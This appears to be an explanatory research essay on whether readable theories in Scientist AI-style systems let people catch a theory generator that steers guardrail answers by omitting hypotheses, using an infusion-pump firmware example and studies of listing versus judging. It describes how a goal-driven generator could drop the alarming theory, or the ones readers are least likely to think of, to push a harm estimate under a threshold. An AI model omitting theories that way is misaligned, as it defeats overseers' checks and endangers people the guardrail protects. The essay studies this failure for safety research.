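# Whether human-readable theories stop an AI theory generator from steering answers by omission

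## How leaving out a hypothesis changes the answer

Some proposed AI systems answer questions roughly as a careful scientist would. A theory generator writes theories that could explain the available data. An estimator then works out how probable each theory is and what it predicts, and the system's answer is an average of those predictions. The designers of the best-known such system also want its theories to be human-readable, written in a form a trained person can follow, such as plain sentences, logic, short equations or causal diagrams, so that people can inspect the reasoning behind an answer.

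A theory generator can change the answer without writing anything false. If it leaves out a theory that predicts trouble, the average moves toward the remaining theories, even if each of those is clear, accurate and well supported. The omission channel is this influence, exerted solely through what the generator does not propose. A readable format helps people find mistakes in the theories they are shown, but it is much less clear that it helps with theories they never see.

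### The Scientist AI proposal

The most developed design of this kind is Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, presented it as an alternative to AI agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world. They worried that training an agent to earn rewards or imitate people could teach it to deceive its operators or resist shutdown. Scientist AI would have no goals. It would explain data and estimate probabilities, and leave any action to people or other systems.

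The theory generator, which the 2025 paper calls a world model, produces causal models, which are sets of statements, in natural or formal language, with links from causes to effects. The estimator, which the paper calls an inference machine, takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is right. It keeps no memory between queries. Later papers from LawZero, the non-profit laboratory that Bengio founded, use different names. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the two parts a generator and an estimator, while *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls them an Explainer, which proposes statements, and a Predictor, which scores them.

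One intended use is as a guardrail around another AI. When that AI proposes an action, the theory generator produces plausible readings of the safety rules, the estimator works out the probability that the action would break at least one of them, and the guardrail rejects the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. In an earlier blog post, *AI Scientists*, Bengio wanted people to choose the threshold and to set it very low where major harm was possible. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a user who asks whether a procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The system puts the procedure's chance of success at 55%, then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, and so returns no prediction.

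Omissions matter more here than in an ordinary forecast because the guardrail blocks an action only if the harm estimate is above a threshold. If an omission lowers the estimate by a few percentage points, from above the threshold to below it, the guardrail permits an action that it should have stopped.

### Averaging over theories

The arithmetic behind the answer is Bayesian. A theory's prior is its probability before the data come in. In Scientist AI the prior favours brevity: it shrinks exponentially with description length, the number of bits it takes to write the theory in a chosen language, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable. The likelihood is the probability that the theory gives to the data actually observed. The posterior is the theory's probability after the data, and it comes from multiplying prior by likelihood and dividing by the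 sum of the same product over all theories:

P(theory | data) = P(theory) × P(data | theory) ÷ Σ [P(theory′) × P(data | theory′)]

To answer a question, the system multiplies each theory's answer by that theory's posterior and adds up the results.

This design averages over theories for safety as well as accuracy. Bengio and colleagues consider two equally good explanations of the data, only one of which implies that an action is harmful. A system that picks a single explanation may pick the reassuring one, whereas an average still gives the warning half the weight. But this protection works only if the alarming theory is included in the average. The exact average covers the whole hypothesis space, meaning every theory the format can express, and for theories about the real world no computer can work through all of them. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and propose to train neural networks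 that sample theories and approximate the average. Any working version of the system will therefore normally omit some theories. How much this matters depends on which theories are missing and how far they would have moved the answer.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent proposes to install new firmware on a hospital's infusion pumps, and a guardrail blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds 5%. Three theories fit the data.

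| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firmware works as documented | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| It also restarts each pump once, briefly | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| It silences the alarm when the battery is low | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.120 |
| Estimate | | | 0.131 |

The estimate is 13.1%, and the guardrail blocks the update.

If the generator never proposes the alarm theory, the two remaining posteriors add up to 0.8. The system rescales them to sum to one, which gives 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375. The new estimate is 0.625 × 0.01 + 0.375 × 0.02 = 0.01375, or just under 1.4%. This is well below the limit, so the update goes through.

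Both theories on the shortened list are readable, and nothing on the list is wrong. Their harm probabilities are the same as in the full calculation, and their posterior probabilities are still in the ratio five to three. Only the denominator of the posterior has changed, and a person reading the theories has no independent way to know what it should have been.

If the missing theory has posterior w and harm probability h, and the remaining theories have an average harm probability of r, then leaving it out lowers the estimate by w × (h − r). Here that is 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.01375), or about 0.117. An omission therefore matters more when the missing theory is more probable and its harm probability is further from the average of the rest. With a harm probability of 0.60, the alarm theory would have carried the full estimate past the 5% threshold even at a posterior of about 0.062. Leaving out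 a theory can also raise the estimate. Without the theory that the firmware works as documented, the estimate would rise to 0.252, and omissions of that sort could lead a guardrail to block harmless actions.

Checking each listed theory more strictly would not have helped. *Grading the Graders* (2026), a paper on verifying the reasoning of language models, distinguishes the claim that every candidate on a list is correct from the claim that every correct candidate is on the list. People easily confuse the two, but neither implies the other. In one of the paper's mathematical tests, the right answer was both 0 and 2, and the system proposed only 2. A checker that substituted the proposed value back into the problem accepted it, since 2 is a solution.

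A more cautious way of combining the theories does not help either. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a committee whose members hold equally plausible theories, one of them true. A majority vote may overrule the member who is right about the danger, so it is safer to act on the most pessimistic prediction. When the theories are not equally plausible, the paper's rule picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, then uses that theory's harm probability as the estimate. With all three firmware theories present, the rule picks the alarm theory and returns 0.60, far above the plain average. Without the alarm theory, it picks the restart theory and returns 0.02, which passes. The rule depends even more than averaging does on which theories are listed, because a single theory can decide the outcome.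 The paper's guarantees assume that the true theory has a prior above zero, but an omitted theory has, in effect, a prior of zero.

### Why a theory goes missing

The most innocent reason for a missing theory is that the generator's search failed to find it. Bengio and colleagues compare the generator to a visually impaired person who must find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Each mountain is a group of good theories, and the altimeter gives the height only where the person stands. The person can make clever guesses from the shape of known terrain, but can't be sure of having found every mountain without visiting every spot. As a partial remedy, they suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories to score. That would keep it from overlooking a published theory, but wouldn't help it find one that nobody has thought of. Even a generator that samples theories at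 exactly the right rates can miss one by chance. A theory with posterior probability 0.2 fails to appear in ten independent draws about 11% of the time.

Training can also bias a generator toward some kinds of theory and away from others. In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested language models on puzzles small enough for a program to list every valid hypothesis. The models had to propose causal graphs that fitted the results of interventions, block structures that fitted a view from above, or logical rules that fitted the results of genetic crosses. As the puzzles grew, the models often kept producing valid hypotheses, but they repeated themselves more and covered a smaller share of the valid set. Models that reason before answering generally did better but showed the same pattern. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and the puzzles are artificial, so the measured rates are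 weak evidence of how a current system would perform on a real question. The arithmetic that explains those rates applies more generally. If a generator has probability p of proposing a theory on each draw, it misses that theory in N draws with probability (1 − p)^N. At p = 0.001, it misses the theory in a hundred draws about 90% of the time.

Drawing more samples does little to correct such a bias. Suppose ten favourite hypotheses make up 99% of a generator's output. Chen and colleagues derive a bound which implies that two hundred draws will then produce at most twelve distinct hypotheses on average, however many valid ones exist. If training has reduced a theory's probability to zero, no number of draws will produce it. Chen and colleagues attribute the concentration to training methods that reward likely or preferred text, and found that changing how the models sample restored only part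 of the missing coverage.

Omission is worrying when it serves a goal, meaning that the generator leaves out a theory because of how its absence changes the answer. Scientist AI's training aims to prevent such goals from forming, but LawZero does not assume that it will succeed, and Fornasiere and colleagues allow that the generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments. The 2025 proposal does argue that hidden agendas are penalized, because a theory with an agenda written into it must be longer and so has a lower prior. This argument applies to the theories a generator writes, but not to its omissions, because leaving out a theory doesn't make any theory on the list longer.

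Over many questions, the three causes should produce different patterns of omission. Failures of search should be roughly random with respect to the answer and become rarer with more computation. A learned bias would keep omitting the same kinds of theory whatever the question. Selection for a goal would follow the quantity w × (h − r), keeping theories that make no difference and removing the few that do. A single list isn't enough to identify the cause. In the firmware case, the two-theory list looks the same and the guardrail makes the same mistake whichever cause produced the list.

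### Four forms of omission

The required format may be unable to express the alarm theory. For example, a causal diagram that allows each effect only one cause cannot show that the alarm fails only when the new firmware and a low battery occur together, so even an honest generator could not propose the theory. Or the format may allow the theory and the generator may not propose it, as in the worked example. In both cases the sum loses a term and the estimate falls to 0.01375.

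Vague wording is a subtler case. The generator might combine the restart theory and the alarm theory into one entry, "the firmware sometimes disturbs normal operation", with a posterior of 0.5. If the estimator considered everything the phrase covers, it would give the entry a harm probability of 0.252, and the overall answer would still be 0.131. If it took the phrase to mean brief restarts, it would give the entry 0.02, and the answer would drop to 0.015. The danger of a vague entry therefore depends on how the estimator interprets it, and a human reader has to interpret it the same way.

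Finally, the generator may state the alarm theory precisely but bury it as entry 340 in a list of 400. If the system averages over the whole list, the estimate stays correct. But human inspection becomes less reliable, because someone who reads only the first thirty entries is reassured and would not notice if the estimator had scored entry 340 badly.

A readable format is most likely to help against vague wording, but only if it is strict. An equation or a logical formula has to specify which variables matter and how they combine. Plain sentences are easier for most people to read, but they allow vagueness. A format might also make it harder to bury a theory in a long list if it limited length and repetition, though those limits are more about the list than about how readable each theory is. The format does nothing by itself about a theory that the generator could have stated but didn't.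 It helps only if a reader notices the gap, and most of the disagreement is about whether readers will. Requiring readability can only worsen the omission of theories that the format cannot express, because restricting the form of theories never adds one to the hypothesis space.

### Five positions

There are five main positions on what, if anything, would close the omission channel.

- Readers will notice gaps: theories in a form that people can inspect invite the question of what is missing, and Fornasiere and colleagues expect explicit causal reasoning to make hidden goals easier to discover.
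- Readers cannot see what is absent: as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, argue, a reviewer can challenge a wrong entry, but finding a missing one means doing the work of writing the list again.
- A neutral estimator makes omissions harmless: if the component that assigns probabilities has no stake in the outcome, the generator can be as partial as it likes, because its proposals count only as far as the estimator supports them.
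- A grammar lets a machine check for omissions: where a finite set of rules generates exactly the theories that the format allows, a program can go through them and find what the generator left out, with no need for a reader to notice anything.
- Some probability belongs to unlisted theories: the system should keep a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed theories is true, so that a short and reassuring list cannot claim all the probability for itself.

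## The case that readable theories let people notice gaps

In their 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues make it a core safety requirement that people understand why the system gives its answers. If a system puts the risk of the firmware update at 1.4% without showing why, an engineer who doubts the figure has no reasoning to challenge. When the system also shows its two theories, someone who knows infusion pumps can ask why neither mentions the alarm, and people who expect readers to catch omissions are counting on such questions.

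### Inspection in Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues expect readable theories to emerge largely from the way the system weighs them. The weighting favours theories that are short and fit the data, and limited computing power also favours theories whose predictions take little computation. They argue that together these pressures push the system toward concise causal mechanisms in words or mathematics, like the explanations human scientists give. The system would write sparse causal models, in which each variable has only a few direct causes. Where no simple law is known, a mechanism could contain a complicated formula or, as a last resort because of their length, the settings of a specialized neural network.

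A user would see a summary first and could then ask for the justification of any part of it, going deeper with each question, as peer reviewers do with a colleague's claims. Another AI could also ask the questions. Bengio and colleagues expect some of the estimator's predictions to be hard to explain, just as a physicist can often judge how water will flow without being able to say how they know.

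Fornasiere and colleagues add that the structure of their design should make hidden goals easier to discover. Predictions have to pass through the readable causal model, which they call an information bottleneck. The system also uses the same words in many contexts, which anchors their meaning. A generator that gave "alarm" a private meaning in one theory would have trouble using the word consistently elsewhere.

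Requiring theories to be human-readable makes it harder to hide premises in them, but the requirement doesn't apply to a theory the generator leaves out. The reader still gets the full case for 1.4% and can compare it with what they know about pumps.

Bengio and colleagues go further in the mid-2026 paper, where they address the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it internally represents when people cannot check the answer themselves. In their design, the Predictor's probabilities for the Explainer's written statements feed into the final answer. They argue that if the answer depends on a plan or motive that words can express, that plan or motive should appear in a sample of the written traces, where auditors can find it. A rationale that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion would produce conflicting probabilities, which training penalizes.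 They concede that this does not fully solve the problem, because some internal representations may have no verbal form.

In the firmware case, though, the shortened list contains no bad rationale or conflicting probabilities for training to penalize. If the generator had a reason for leaving out the alarm theory, nothing requires it to write that reason down. The Predictor can also answer without the Explainer, and then there is no trace to read.

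*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) gives another reason for caution. It proves that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. An agent that reports its beliefs and one that gives whatever answers people would judge true can behave identically throughout training and diverge afterwards. LawZero's training does not reward answers for satisfying a judge, so the theorem may not apply to it directly. But a written trace is also behaviour, so a good record of traces is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks.

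### Audited world models before Scientist AI

The idea that experts should audit an AI's model of the world predates the 2025 proposal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) called for AI systems to come with a quantitative safety guarantee. This would require a world model to predict the effects of an AI's outputs, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier to check that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee is only as good as the world model, so the paper required the model to cover every potential future effect relevant to safety. An auditor therefore has to look for missing effects as well as wrong ones.

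Dalrymple and colleagues ranked ways of building the world model from level 0 to level 5, by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A black-box simulator is at level 1. Causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, even if machine learning helped to produce them. The paper acknowledges that models of human behaviour may have to sacrifice accuracy to stay readable. It proposes that these models list a set of things people might do, instead of predicting behaviour precisely, and that the verifier check that the system is safe for each of them. This keeps the model readable, but somebody has to notice if the set is too small. A year later, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) listed world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and described them as still challenging to build.

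Checking a theory for mistakes is a familiar skill, but a reader can notice a missing theory only if something in the text or in their own knowledge suggests that it should be there.

### Empty slots

A format can reserve a place for each possibility, so that a missing one leaves a blank. The best-known example is the periodic table, which the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev first published in 1869. Two years later, he explained in *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements* that an element's properties should fit in among those of its four neighbours, two in its row and two in its column.

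He illustrated the method with indium. Chemists knew that about 38 units of indium by weight combined with a standard amount of oxygen, but they didn't know which multiple of 38 was the atomic weight. It could be 38, 76, 114, 152 or higher. Potassium already occupied the place at 38, and the second column had no vacancy at 76. An element at 152 would have had striking properties that indium lacked. But there was an open space at 114, between cadmium at 112 and tin at 118, and an element there should have a weakly basic oxide, as indium does.

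Mendeleev then used the same reasoning on blanks that no known element could fill. Chemists found three of the missing elements within fifteen years.

| Blank in 1871 | Predicted atomic weight | Predicted density | Element and year of discovery | Modern atomic weight | Modern density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eka-aluminium | 68 | 6.0 | Gallium, 1875 | 69.7 | 5.9 |
| Eka-boron | 44 | – | Scandium, 1879 | 45.0 | – |
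| Eka-silicon | 72 | 5.5 | Germanium, 1886 | 72.6 | 5.3 |

Theories about a firmware update don't follow a periodic law, but a required format can still arrange their predictions in a grid. Suppose the format for each theory has twelve cells, covering the update's effects on the pump's flow rate, display, alarm and network link on mains power, on a low battery and during a restart. If the alarm theory is missing, both remaining theories have "no effect" in the cell for the alarm on a low battery. An engineer can see that all the listed theories agree on this point and ask whether anyone has tested it. The mid-2026 LawZero design has one similar required entry, because its Explainer must consider whether a reported claim is true.

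A grid can only show blanks in the rows and columns its designer thought of. Argon is the standard example. Its atomic weight, about 40, put it next to potassium and calcium, but Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms* notes that the periodic system of the time seemed to have no place for it. Its discoverers, Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay, first tried to fit it into the existing layout. In a lecture that Le Moyne College reprints, Ramsay recalled their guess that argon was a mixture of three gases with nearly equal atomic weights, as iron, cobalt and nickel have. The table had no blank for argon because the whole column it belonged to was missing.

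Once chemists had added the column to the periodic table, they could use its gaps to predict new elements. Scientific American's *Members of the Argon Group* describes a gap between helium (atomic weight 4) and argon (40), where an element about 16 units heavier than helium would fit. Ramsay and his colleagues looked for it, and in 1898 they found neon, along with krypton and xenon.

A grid can also have slots for things that do not exist. Mendeleev predicted an alkali metal with an atomic weight of 175, which he called eka-caesium, but there is no such metal. He had not allowed for the lanthanides, a run of similar metals that changes the spacing of the heavier rows. A reader who treats every blank as an omission will ask the generator for theories that nobody needs.

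### Missing arrows

A missing arrow in a causal diagram is a more flexible kind of blank. These diagrams have a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose book *Causality* (2000) set out much of the modern theory, stressed that leaving out an arrow makes a stronger claim than drawing one. An arrow from firmware to alarm means only that the firmware may affect the alarm directly, while a missing arrow rules out any direct effect.

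The mathematics makes this precise. In a diagram without loops, the joint probability of all the variables is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | causes of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | causes of xₙ)

Suppose the three variables are the firmware version F, the battery level B and the alarm A. If both F and B have arrows to A, the last factor is P(A | F, B). Without the arrow from F, that factor becomes P(A | B), so the chance that the alarm sounds on a low battery must be the same for the old firmware and the new. A technician can test that by installing the update on one spare pump and draining its battery.

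To catch omissions this way, a reader has to look at the whole list of theories. A single diagram without the arrow from F to A is just one theory among several. But if the reader overlays all the diagrams and none of them has the arrow, the average gives a direct effect zero probability, even though nobody wrote that down and the evidence may not support it. In the firmware case, the overlay would show which theory is missing.

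LawZero's design allows this. Bengio and colleagues let the Explainer propose a directed graph over its statements, which determines how to factor the joint probability. But the graph is optional, and a graph used only to organize a calculation implies less than one of Pearl's. A missing arrow in it means that two statements are independent once certain others are known, but doesn't specify what would happen if somebody intervened.

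There are also many missing arrows. A diagram with 20 variables has 190 pairs, so one with 25 arrows leaves 165 pairs unconnected. The preference for sparse models adds to the problem by favoring diagrams in which nearly every pair is unconnected for innocent reasons. Readers will have to judge for themselves which missing arrows matter. If the diagram leaves out the alarm entirely, they have no pair to examine. An arrow that is present can also hide a missing theory. If, in one listed theory, the firmware makes the alarm slightly louder, the overlay shows an arrow from firmware to alarm, and the theory that the firmware silences the alarm can be missing without leaving a gap.

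### Data that no listed theory explains

Argon had no slot in the periodic table, but it affected a measurement. Nitrogen taken from air was always about half a percent denser than nitrogen released from chemical compounds. According to the Science History Institute's *William Ramsay*, this observation by Rayleigh led Ramsay to search the air for a denser, unknown gas. The accepted account of the air was readable, and its failure to fit the data showed that it was incomplete.

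The same thing can happen with a list of theories, if the format shows how well each theory fits in absolute terms. Suppose a trial ward installs the update and one pump's log shows its battery at 4% and no alarm. The two listed theories each give this observation a probability of 0.001, while the alarm theory, which was left off the list, gives it 0.6. On the shortened list, Bayes' rule multiplies both theories' probabilities by 0.001 and rescales them to sum to one. They return to 0.625 and 0.375, and the guardrail still reports a risk of 1.4%. If the alarm theory had been on the list, its probability would have risen from 0.2 to more than 0.99.

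The rescaled posteriors don't show that anything is wrong, but a reader who also sees that even the best theory gave the observation a one-in-a-thousand chance has good reason to suspect that a theory is missing. The reader still has to use judgment, because if each log entry has a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking this odd, about ten in ten thousand will do so even when the list of theories is complete.

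People also can't tell from an anomaly alone what is missing, and a wrong theory can seem to explain it. According to the Linda Hall Library's account of Ramsay, many chemists, including Mendeleev, at first suggested that argon was a form of nitrogen with three atoms per molecule. This was reasonable because three nitrogen atoms have a combined atomic weight of about 42, close to argon's 40. A generator trying to keep a theory off the list could offer a substitute like this, and the data would no longer look unexplained.

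Worse, there may be no anomaly to find. Fornasiere and colleagues describe two theories that are equally consistent with all past observations. Scientist AI would average over them and would not look for an experiment to separate them. If the generator proposes only one, that theory still fits all the data, so there is no anomaly to suggest that another is missing. This can happen in the original firmware case. Before anyone installs the update, no pump has run the new firmware on a low battery, so the theory that it works as documented and the theory that it silences the alarm can fit the existing data equally well. Guardrails often face this situation because they have to judge an action before its effects are in the data.

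### Theories the reader already holds

Readers can also notice gaps by comparing a theory with their own list of possible explanations. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the American geologist T. C. Chamberlin warned that investigators grow fond of their first explanation and start to interpret the facts in its light. He recommended considering every reasonable explanation before favouring any. He used the Great Lakes basins as an example. Rivers had cut valleys there, ice had deepened them and the crust had sunk beneath them, so a geologist who stopped after finding one of these causes would have missed the other two.

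To apply the method to a theory generator, an engineer writes down the ways an update could go wrong, then looks for each of them on the generated list. Any serious theory missing from the generated list is a witness, a concrete item that proves the list incomplete. The engineer needs readable theories to compare the lists, because nobody can tell whether a pattern of numbers inside a neural network is the same theory as "it silences the alarm". Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a related check on the format, which is whether a program can translate a theory into natural language and back with little error.

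The physicist John Platt offered a way to find gaps without having the missing theory in mind. In *Strong Inference* (1964), he urged scientists to devise alternative hypotheses, run an experiment whose possible results would each exclude at least one of them, and repeat the process with the survivors. A reader can work through this procedure on paper. For example, both listed theories predict that the alarm would sound if a technician drained an updated pump's battery, so this experiment could not separate them. But the other obvious outcome is silence, which neither theory allows for. The engineer can notice this gap just by imagining the silence, without knowing what in the firmware might cause it.

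Developers could also run the comparison in advance. At level 2 of their ranking, Dalrymple and colleagues would check whether a machine-learned generator of causal models gives enough credence to specific human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature. This test would detect a generator that systematically suppressed a known theory, but it would miss one that suppressed only new theories, which are much of the reason for building the system.

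All these comparisons depend on what the reader knows and considers. Platt's procedure is also weak when the list of theories is short, because eliminating all but one supports the remaining theory only if the true theory was on the list. Otherwise, well-designed experiments can leave readers more confident in a false theory than they were at the start. Measuring how well people make these comparisons in practice requires experiments.

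### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, July 2026) introduced the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a working set of tools that makes a language-model agent keep an explicit, readable record of its hypotheses. The protocol was a response to evidence that agents have poor research habits. An analysis cited in the paper found that agents ignored evidence in about two-thirds of the runs examined, and revised a belief after a refutation in only about a quarter of cases.

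The agent enters each hypothesis as a sentence, with a probability that it is true and a prediction that a test could check. To change the probability, it must attach a piece of evidence and a written reason. The software lets the agent declare a hypothesis supported only if its probability is at least 0.8, and refuted only if it is at most 0.2. If further testing is impossible, the agent can shelve the hypothesis with an explanation. It can also refine a hypothesis or merge several, and the register records which hypotheses came from which. The register never overwrites anything, and each event carries a code computed from the one before, so later tampering can be detected.

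Takahara and Mizoguchi tried the protocol on three problems in materials science. In each, the agent had to work out which crystal structures a fixed computer model of atomic forces favors for a family of compounds, and why. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 registered sixteen hypotheses, settled or shelved all of them and reached a final rule with a probability of 0.97. A comparison agent with the same language model and computing tools, but no register, spent 83% of its research steps on tests and never explicitly updated a belief. The comparison is based on three runs of each agent.

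A reader of the register can check how evidence changed a hypothesis's probability. One hypothesis, for example, began at 0.35 and fell to 0.16 after a piece of evidence counted against it. By Bayes' rule, that drop implies that the evidence was about 2.8 times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. A materials scientist can look up the evidence and decide whether it deserved that much weight. The reader can also see what replaced a rejected idea and rerun the agent's analysis scripts, which the system keeps.

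Other things are harder to check. The agent states its probabilities instead of calculating them, and it certifies its own computational evidence as trustworthy. No hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 was overturned. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have reserved high probabilities for ideas that deserved them, or may not have tested its favourites severely enough. The register holds the tests the agent attached, so a reader choosing between these explanations has to think of tests it could have run but didn't.

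The same is true of hypotheses. The append-only log prevents a registered idea from being deleted, but an idea that the agent never registers leaves no trace in it. The register also has no natural place for an anomaly, since each piece of evidence belongs to some hypothesis. A result that fits none of them can go only into the agent's separate notes or its final report. In one respect, an omission does less damage here than in Scientist AI. Each hypothesis has its own probability, and the probabilities need not sum to one, so omitting a hypothesis doesn't automatically raise the probabilities of the others.

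Takahara and Mizoguchi also reran one of the problems on weaker language models, using the same instructions and tools. GPT-5.5 registered an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run, GPT-5.4-mini 6.7 and GPT-4.1 4.0. Most of the difference came from follow-up work. Based on the reported shares, each model proposed roughly two to four entirely new hypotheses per run, and GPT-5.5 then produced many more by refining and merging. Yet in two of its three runs, GPT-4.1 settled or shelved every hypothesis it had proposed, nine in total. Someone reading only one of those two registers could not have told how much further a stronger model took the same question.

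## The case that readers cannot see what is absent

A reader can test and reject a wrong theory on a list, but not one that is missing, and the only sure way to prove that the list lacks a theory is to produce it. An engineer may suspect that two theories about the pump firmware are too few, but can't show it without thinking of another, such as "it silences the alarm when the battery is low". Thinking of such theories is hard, which is why people want a generator to do it.

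### Two worlds that look the same

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen and colleagues give a short proof of this asymmetry. It covers any list that should contain every member of some set, such as the acceptable answers to an exam question or the serious explanations of some data. They give the reviewer a perfect judge, which reveals at once whether any candidate the reviewer names belongs. But the reviewer doesn't have time to name every candidate not on the list, and isn't told how many members there should be or which areas the list covers.

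Under these rules, a reviewer can easily find wrong entries by asking about each entry in turn, but can't find missing ones that way. Suppose a format can express 1,000 theories and the list contains two. The reviewer asks about 900 of the other 998 and learns that none of them is a serious explanation. The list may be complete, or one of the 98 theories the reviewer never asked about may be serious. The reviewer gets the same answers in both cases and so reaches the same verdict, which must be wrong in one of them. To tell the two cases apart, the reviewer would have to name the missing theory, which means searching outside the list.

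A more readable format would not change this. At best, it would let people judge every theory they read without error, and the proof already assumes they can.

Chen and colleagues conclude only that a reviewer cannot certify that nothing is missing, and they allow that a reviewer may still notice an omission. Someone who checked for 900 of the 998 theories, chosen at random, would find a single missing one about 90% of the time. Most hypothesis spaces are far too large to check this way, so a reader's chances depend on knowing where to look. A generator that omitted theories for a purpose would do best to omit the ones its readers were least likely to think of.

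Outside information can also reveal a gap without revealing what belongs in it. Anyone who knows that a set has ten members can tell that a list of nine is incomplete. The blanks in Mendeleev's periodic table provided this kind of information, and a program that lists every theory a grammar allows could provide it too. But for theories written in plain sentences, nobody knows the total. Knowing that a theory is missing also doesn't correct the answer, because the guardrail can't calculate how much harm a theory predicts without the theory itself.

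### Judging and listing

This would matter less if reviewers were good at thinking of the missing items. Chen and colleagues tested language models, not people. In one experiment, they gave a model fifteen English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", and asked it either to list every word that satisfied the rule or to answer yes or no for each word separately. They used 240 such puzzles and scored both tasks with F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if the model includes most of the right words and few wrong ones.

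They ran four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. From the smallest to the largest, the score for judging rose from 0.60 to 0.77 and the score for listing from 0.26 to 0.48. The gap narrowed at first and then stayed at about 0.29. With whole numbers and rules like "is prime", the models scored 0.94 to 1.00 for judging but only 0.66 to 0.79 for listing. The prompt contained every candidate, so the models didn't have to think of any, but they still fell short when they had to produce the whole set in one go.

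Other results suggest that the weakness is easy to avoid in some settings. Chen and colleagues asked three of the Qwen models to write the rule as a short program, then ran the program over the words, and the scores were 0.98 or higher. The smallest model could state the rule almost perfectly but scored 0.26 when listing its members. Reasoning before answering also helped. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 0.67 for listing and 0.93 for judging with reasoning off, and 0.98 for both with reasoning on. Claude Opus 4.8 nearly closed its gap between listing and judging too, presumably because a model that works step by step can apply the rule to each word in turn.

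Both remedies need a compact rule, which the prompt stated here. Programming problems instead come with a description and some examples. Chen and colleagues asked models to write test suites to decide which programs solved a problem. On one benchmark, the Qwen models' suites accepted only 19–42% of the correct programs, mostly because the models got the expected outputs wrong or invented requirements. Reasoning cut the gap between judging programs and writing suites from 0.27 to 0.10 for Opus 4.8, but did not help GPT-5.1.

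Theory generation can resemble either case. In a formal format, a machine can check each candidate against a compact rule such as "fits these data and takes at most forty bits". A request for "every serious way this update could hurt a patient" doesn't give the machine such a rule.

### Planted omissions

Readers of theories usually start from somebody else's list. To imitate this, Chen and colleagues gave models answer keys for 240 vocabulary questions, each asking for all the words with a given meaning. They told the models to remove wrong answers and add missing ones. Some keys were correct, some had two wrong words added, and some had two right words deleted.

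| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Deleted words restored | Needless additions per correct key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The smaller models did add words, about one to each answer key that needed none, but they rarely added the right ones. The largest model restored more of the deleted words, but it also added far more words of every kind. The answer keys came from WordNet, a lexical database that leaves out some synonyms, so a few of the "needless" additions may have been correct.

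Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the fifteen-word puzzles, where a mechanical rule settles every case, with GPT-5.1 as the reviewer. It caught planted wrong words 94% of the time and restored deleted ones 64% of the time. These raw rates are much more even, but GPT-5.1 also removed words from 64% of the correct keys and added words to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 30 percentage points for wrong words and 9 for omissions, and the 9 could be due to chance. An earlier run gave 28 and 4.

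The proof cannot explain that result, because a reviewer has time to check all fifteen words. GPT-5.1 reviewed badly, and a model that reasoned through the words one at a time might do much better. Chen and colleagues did not try telling the reviewer how many entries to expect, giving it a checklist of categories, or combining several independent reviewers. Their numbers are therefore weaker evidence than their proof about what a well-equipped reviewer could find.

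They tried having a model check itself by answering the same question ten times and then judging every candidate in the pooled answers. The pools contained at most 55% of the right answers on average, and the final lists were no better overall than a single attempt.

If reviewers mostly remove entries, each round of review deletes some wrong ones and leaves every omission in place. The list looks more trustworthy after each round because everything on it has survived scrutiny, but it is no more complete. Three rounds of expert review could leave the firmware list with the same two theories and the same estimate of 1.4%.

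### School tests and clinical notes

Chen and colleagues saw signs of this drift in a corpus of 43,227 scored items from a working system that used ten language models to write school-test questions. For fill-in-the-blank questions, a model had to list every acceptable answer. Among 2,586 failures on open-ended questions like these, a commercial AI grader attributed 316 to missing answers and 33 to wrong ones. As the models critiqued their own answer keys over successive rounds, wrong answers became rarer and missing ones more common.

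The corpus supports the direction of the error, but the ten-to-one ratio is unreliable. When the grader regraded open questions it had failed, it failed them again only 25% of the time, and no independent rater checked its diagnoses.

An incomplete answer key can also do damage that its users don't see. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a small model to name a whole number that met a stated condition. They rewarded some copies using the full set of correct answers and others using a model-written key that contained 93% of them. The copies trained on the incomplete key were 1.9 percentage points less accurate on average and did worse in all six paired runs. On a vocabulary task, where the key contained only 51% of the reference answers, the difference was 18.5 points, although the reference there was WordNet, which is itself incomplete. When scored against their own key, the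 copies trained on incomplete keys had improved substantially.

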